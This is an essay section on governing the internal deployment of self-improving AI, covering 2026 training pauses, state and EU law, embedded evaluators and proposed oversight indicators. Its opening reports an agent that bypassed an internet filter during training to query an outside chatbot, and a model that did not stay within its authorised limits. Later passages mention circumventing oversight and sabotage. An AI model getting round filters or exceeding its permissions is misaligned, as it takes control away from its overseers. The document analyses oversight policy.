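OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, mostly after something went wrong. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In late September it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that bypassed an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot.

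These pauses show that a large company can stop valuable work at short notice, which people often doubt. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had escaped, and it had to find out what was wrong while the work was stopped.

The company also shelved the planned October public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The tests prevented a release, but a model that never reaches customers can still help to build the next one. Of the year's delays, Anthropic's postponement of its next training run to January comes closest to a check before training starts, because the company made any extension of the delay depend on its safety work.

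Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. METR's review gives an idea of how useful such access is. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and a lot of unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published, but METR could disclose whether the removals had affected its findings.

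Evaluators who work inside the company could learn of a handover before it happens instead of reviewing it 16 weeks later. For them to review it beforehand, the company would have to tell them whenever it planned to widen a system's permissions, and wait for their answer. It would also have to settle what happens if they object. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment, or auditors and supervisors based inside certain companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at power plants, and with the federal office that supervises national banks.

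### Laws on internal deployment

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI as a product, with duties that begin when a company offers it to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines models that companies keep for internal use. These models may have fewer safeguards and more freedom than the public versions. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal research agent might be able to change code and launch training runs.

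California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public transparency reports they require cover only external releases. But large developers must also describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months they must send regulators a confidential summary of these assessments.

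Both laws have one provision that comes close to requiring a prior analysis. It obliges a developer to review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company that gradually moves a model from trials to daily research can decide for itself when extensive use began, or conclude that it has not.

The laws also let the company decide which changes are large enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it, connects it to new tools and gives it new tasks every day in February. By March the model may be very different, although no single change seemed important enough to disclose.

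Regulators would struggle to check the summaries anyway, because they do not receive the underlying test results and neither law gives them an independent way to verify what a company tells them. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California protects certain employees who report concerns, and New York requires large developers to register. These measures help regulators find out who is building powerful AI and when it has gone wrong, but regulators still learn little about what a company is about to start.

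The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper think includes most internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they doubt that a company using AI to develop commercial models would qualify, and nobody has tested the limits of either provision.

Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act commit to assessing the most serious risks throughout a model's life. They must reassess when a change, such as access to more tools, materially undermines their earlier case for safety. In principle, this suits a self-improving system better than a quarterly deadline. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether a change is material. It must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For purely internal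 models, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's procedures.

A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights. It would ban developers from deploying a system without complying, but the ban would apply only when they made the system available outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials knowing there was anything to ask for.

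Companies have written separate documents to meet these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who complains that Anthropic's equivalent document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a regulator enforcing that document could not hold Anthropic to its more demanding voluntary policy.

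### Indicators, and limits on the pace

Laws could ask for more useful information. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how far automation has gone and whether oversight is keeping up:

| Source | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparison of AI, people and mixed teams; share of staged sabotage that oversight catches; results of misalignment tests; fall in the computing power needed for a given performance |
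| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Day-to-day records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Company organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions AI systems may take with and without human approval |

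The indicators are most useful together. If AI systems are making more of the important decisions and people are finding more defects in the systems' work, the company has a problem it could not see from either number alone. The most important measure is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. More automation could widen this gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by freeing people to do the checking.

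The list of permitted actions may be the most valuable item for prior analysis. When a company lets AI systems launch training runs without approval, somebody has to add that permission to the list. Gradual automation otherwise has no such moment of decision, and a rule could require an analysis before certain additions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider such lists one of the easier indicators to start with. Tracing defects back through AI-produced work would take far more effort.

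Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard indicators, including how they decide whether to widen a system's internal use. They also suggest limiting how far abilities may rise within a given period. Suppose the limit for any three months were the progress made in six months at today's pace. A company progressing at today's pace would never reach it, but one progressing ten times as fast would reach it in about 18 days and then have more than ten weeks to study what it had built.

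Such a limit burdens no one unless AI progress accelerates, so it should be easier to accept now than later. The main difficulty is measuring abilities. Models outgrow tests quickly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, and a company near its limit would have a reason to avoid tests on which its model did well. An outside body would probably have to choose and run the tests.

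### Whether this adds up to a prior analysis

A prior analysis must describe the possible outcomes, explain how harm could occur, give testable conditions for starting, and specify when and how to stop. The table compares these requirements with the current arrangements and with two others that are still mostly proposals.

| Arrangement | Possible outcomes | Paths to harm | Conditions for starting | Stopping |
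|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and reports | Little beyond a faster pace | Detailed for present models | Strong, but only recommended | Optional unless competitors' positions allow it |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks | Levels of automation | Partly | Safety case before large internal use at Google DeepMind | Halt at OpenAI's highest level until safeguards exist |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | The company's own assessment | Review before "extensive" use | No |
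| EU code of practice | No | Assessed throughout a model's life | The company's own criteria | Reassessment after material changes |
| The 2026 pauses | No | Found after incidents | Mostly for restarting | Yes, but improvised |
| Embedded evaluators | If somebody asks them | Could find them early | Only if the company must wait for them | Can raise the alarm |
| Safety case before a run | If its scope requires it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if written in |

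Companies have done the most work on the paths to harm, and Anthropic's report would be a good basis for that part of an analysis. They have done the least work on outcomes, and none of these arrangements requires a developer to state how far a self-improving process might go before it stops or somebody stops it. Conitzer's working group tried to answer the same question and could not.

The arrangements also tend to begin too late. Regulators get summaries, reviewers get finished reports, and pauses follow incidents. The exceptions are reviews before internal deployment, which companies mostly run themselves. A developer could turn these arrangements into a prior analysis by writing a safety case before each major handover and giving it to embedded evaluators. This would not require a new law, but developers can currently choose not to do it.

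### Cost, state power and less careful rivals

Some of these measures would be expensive, especially new systems for tracking AI-produced work, and small developers could not afford what Anthropic can. Anthropic wants the burden to fall mainly on the companies with the most capable systems, as do Chan and colleagues. For those companies, lost time is a bigger problem than the expense, though a planned two-week review should be less disruptive than OpenAI's unplanned pause of the same length.

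A more worrying objection is that governments might misuse the power to stop AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. A right to halt training carries much more of this risk than a duty to report indicators, which gives officials little leverage. Lawmakers could limit that right by setting the grounds for a halt in advance, having independent bodies assess the evidence, and letting companies appeal to a court.

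The risk of abuse already exists under current law, since the US Commerce Department needed no new law to restrict access to Anthropic's models. A law requiring officials to give reasons would restrain both them and the companies.

The last objection, raised by Anthropic, is that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. A national rule would bind a company's domestic rivals equally, but foreign developers could still gain an advantage. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop tools to verify compliance with future international agreements, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

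Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, thinks conditions are not enough and that the company should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement at all. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he calls the matter "a political problem now, not a technical problem". Both he and Anthropic doubt that the companies can be left to restrain themselves, but Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.
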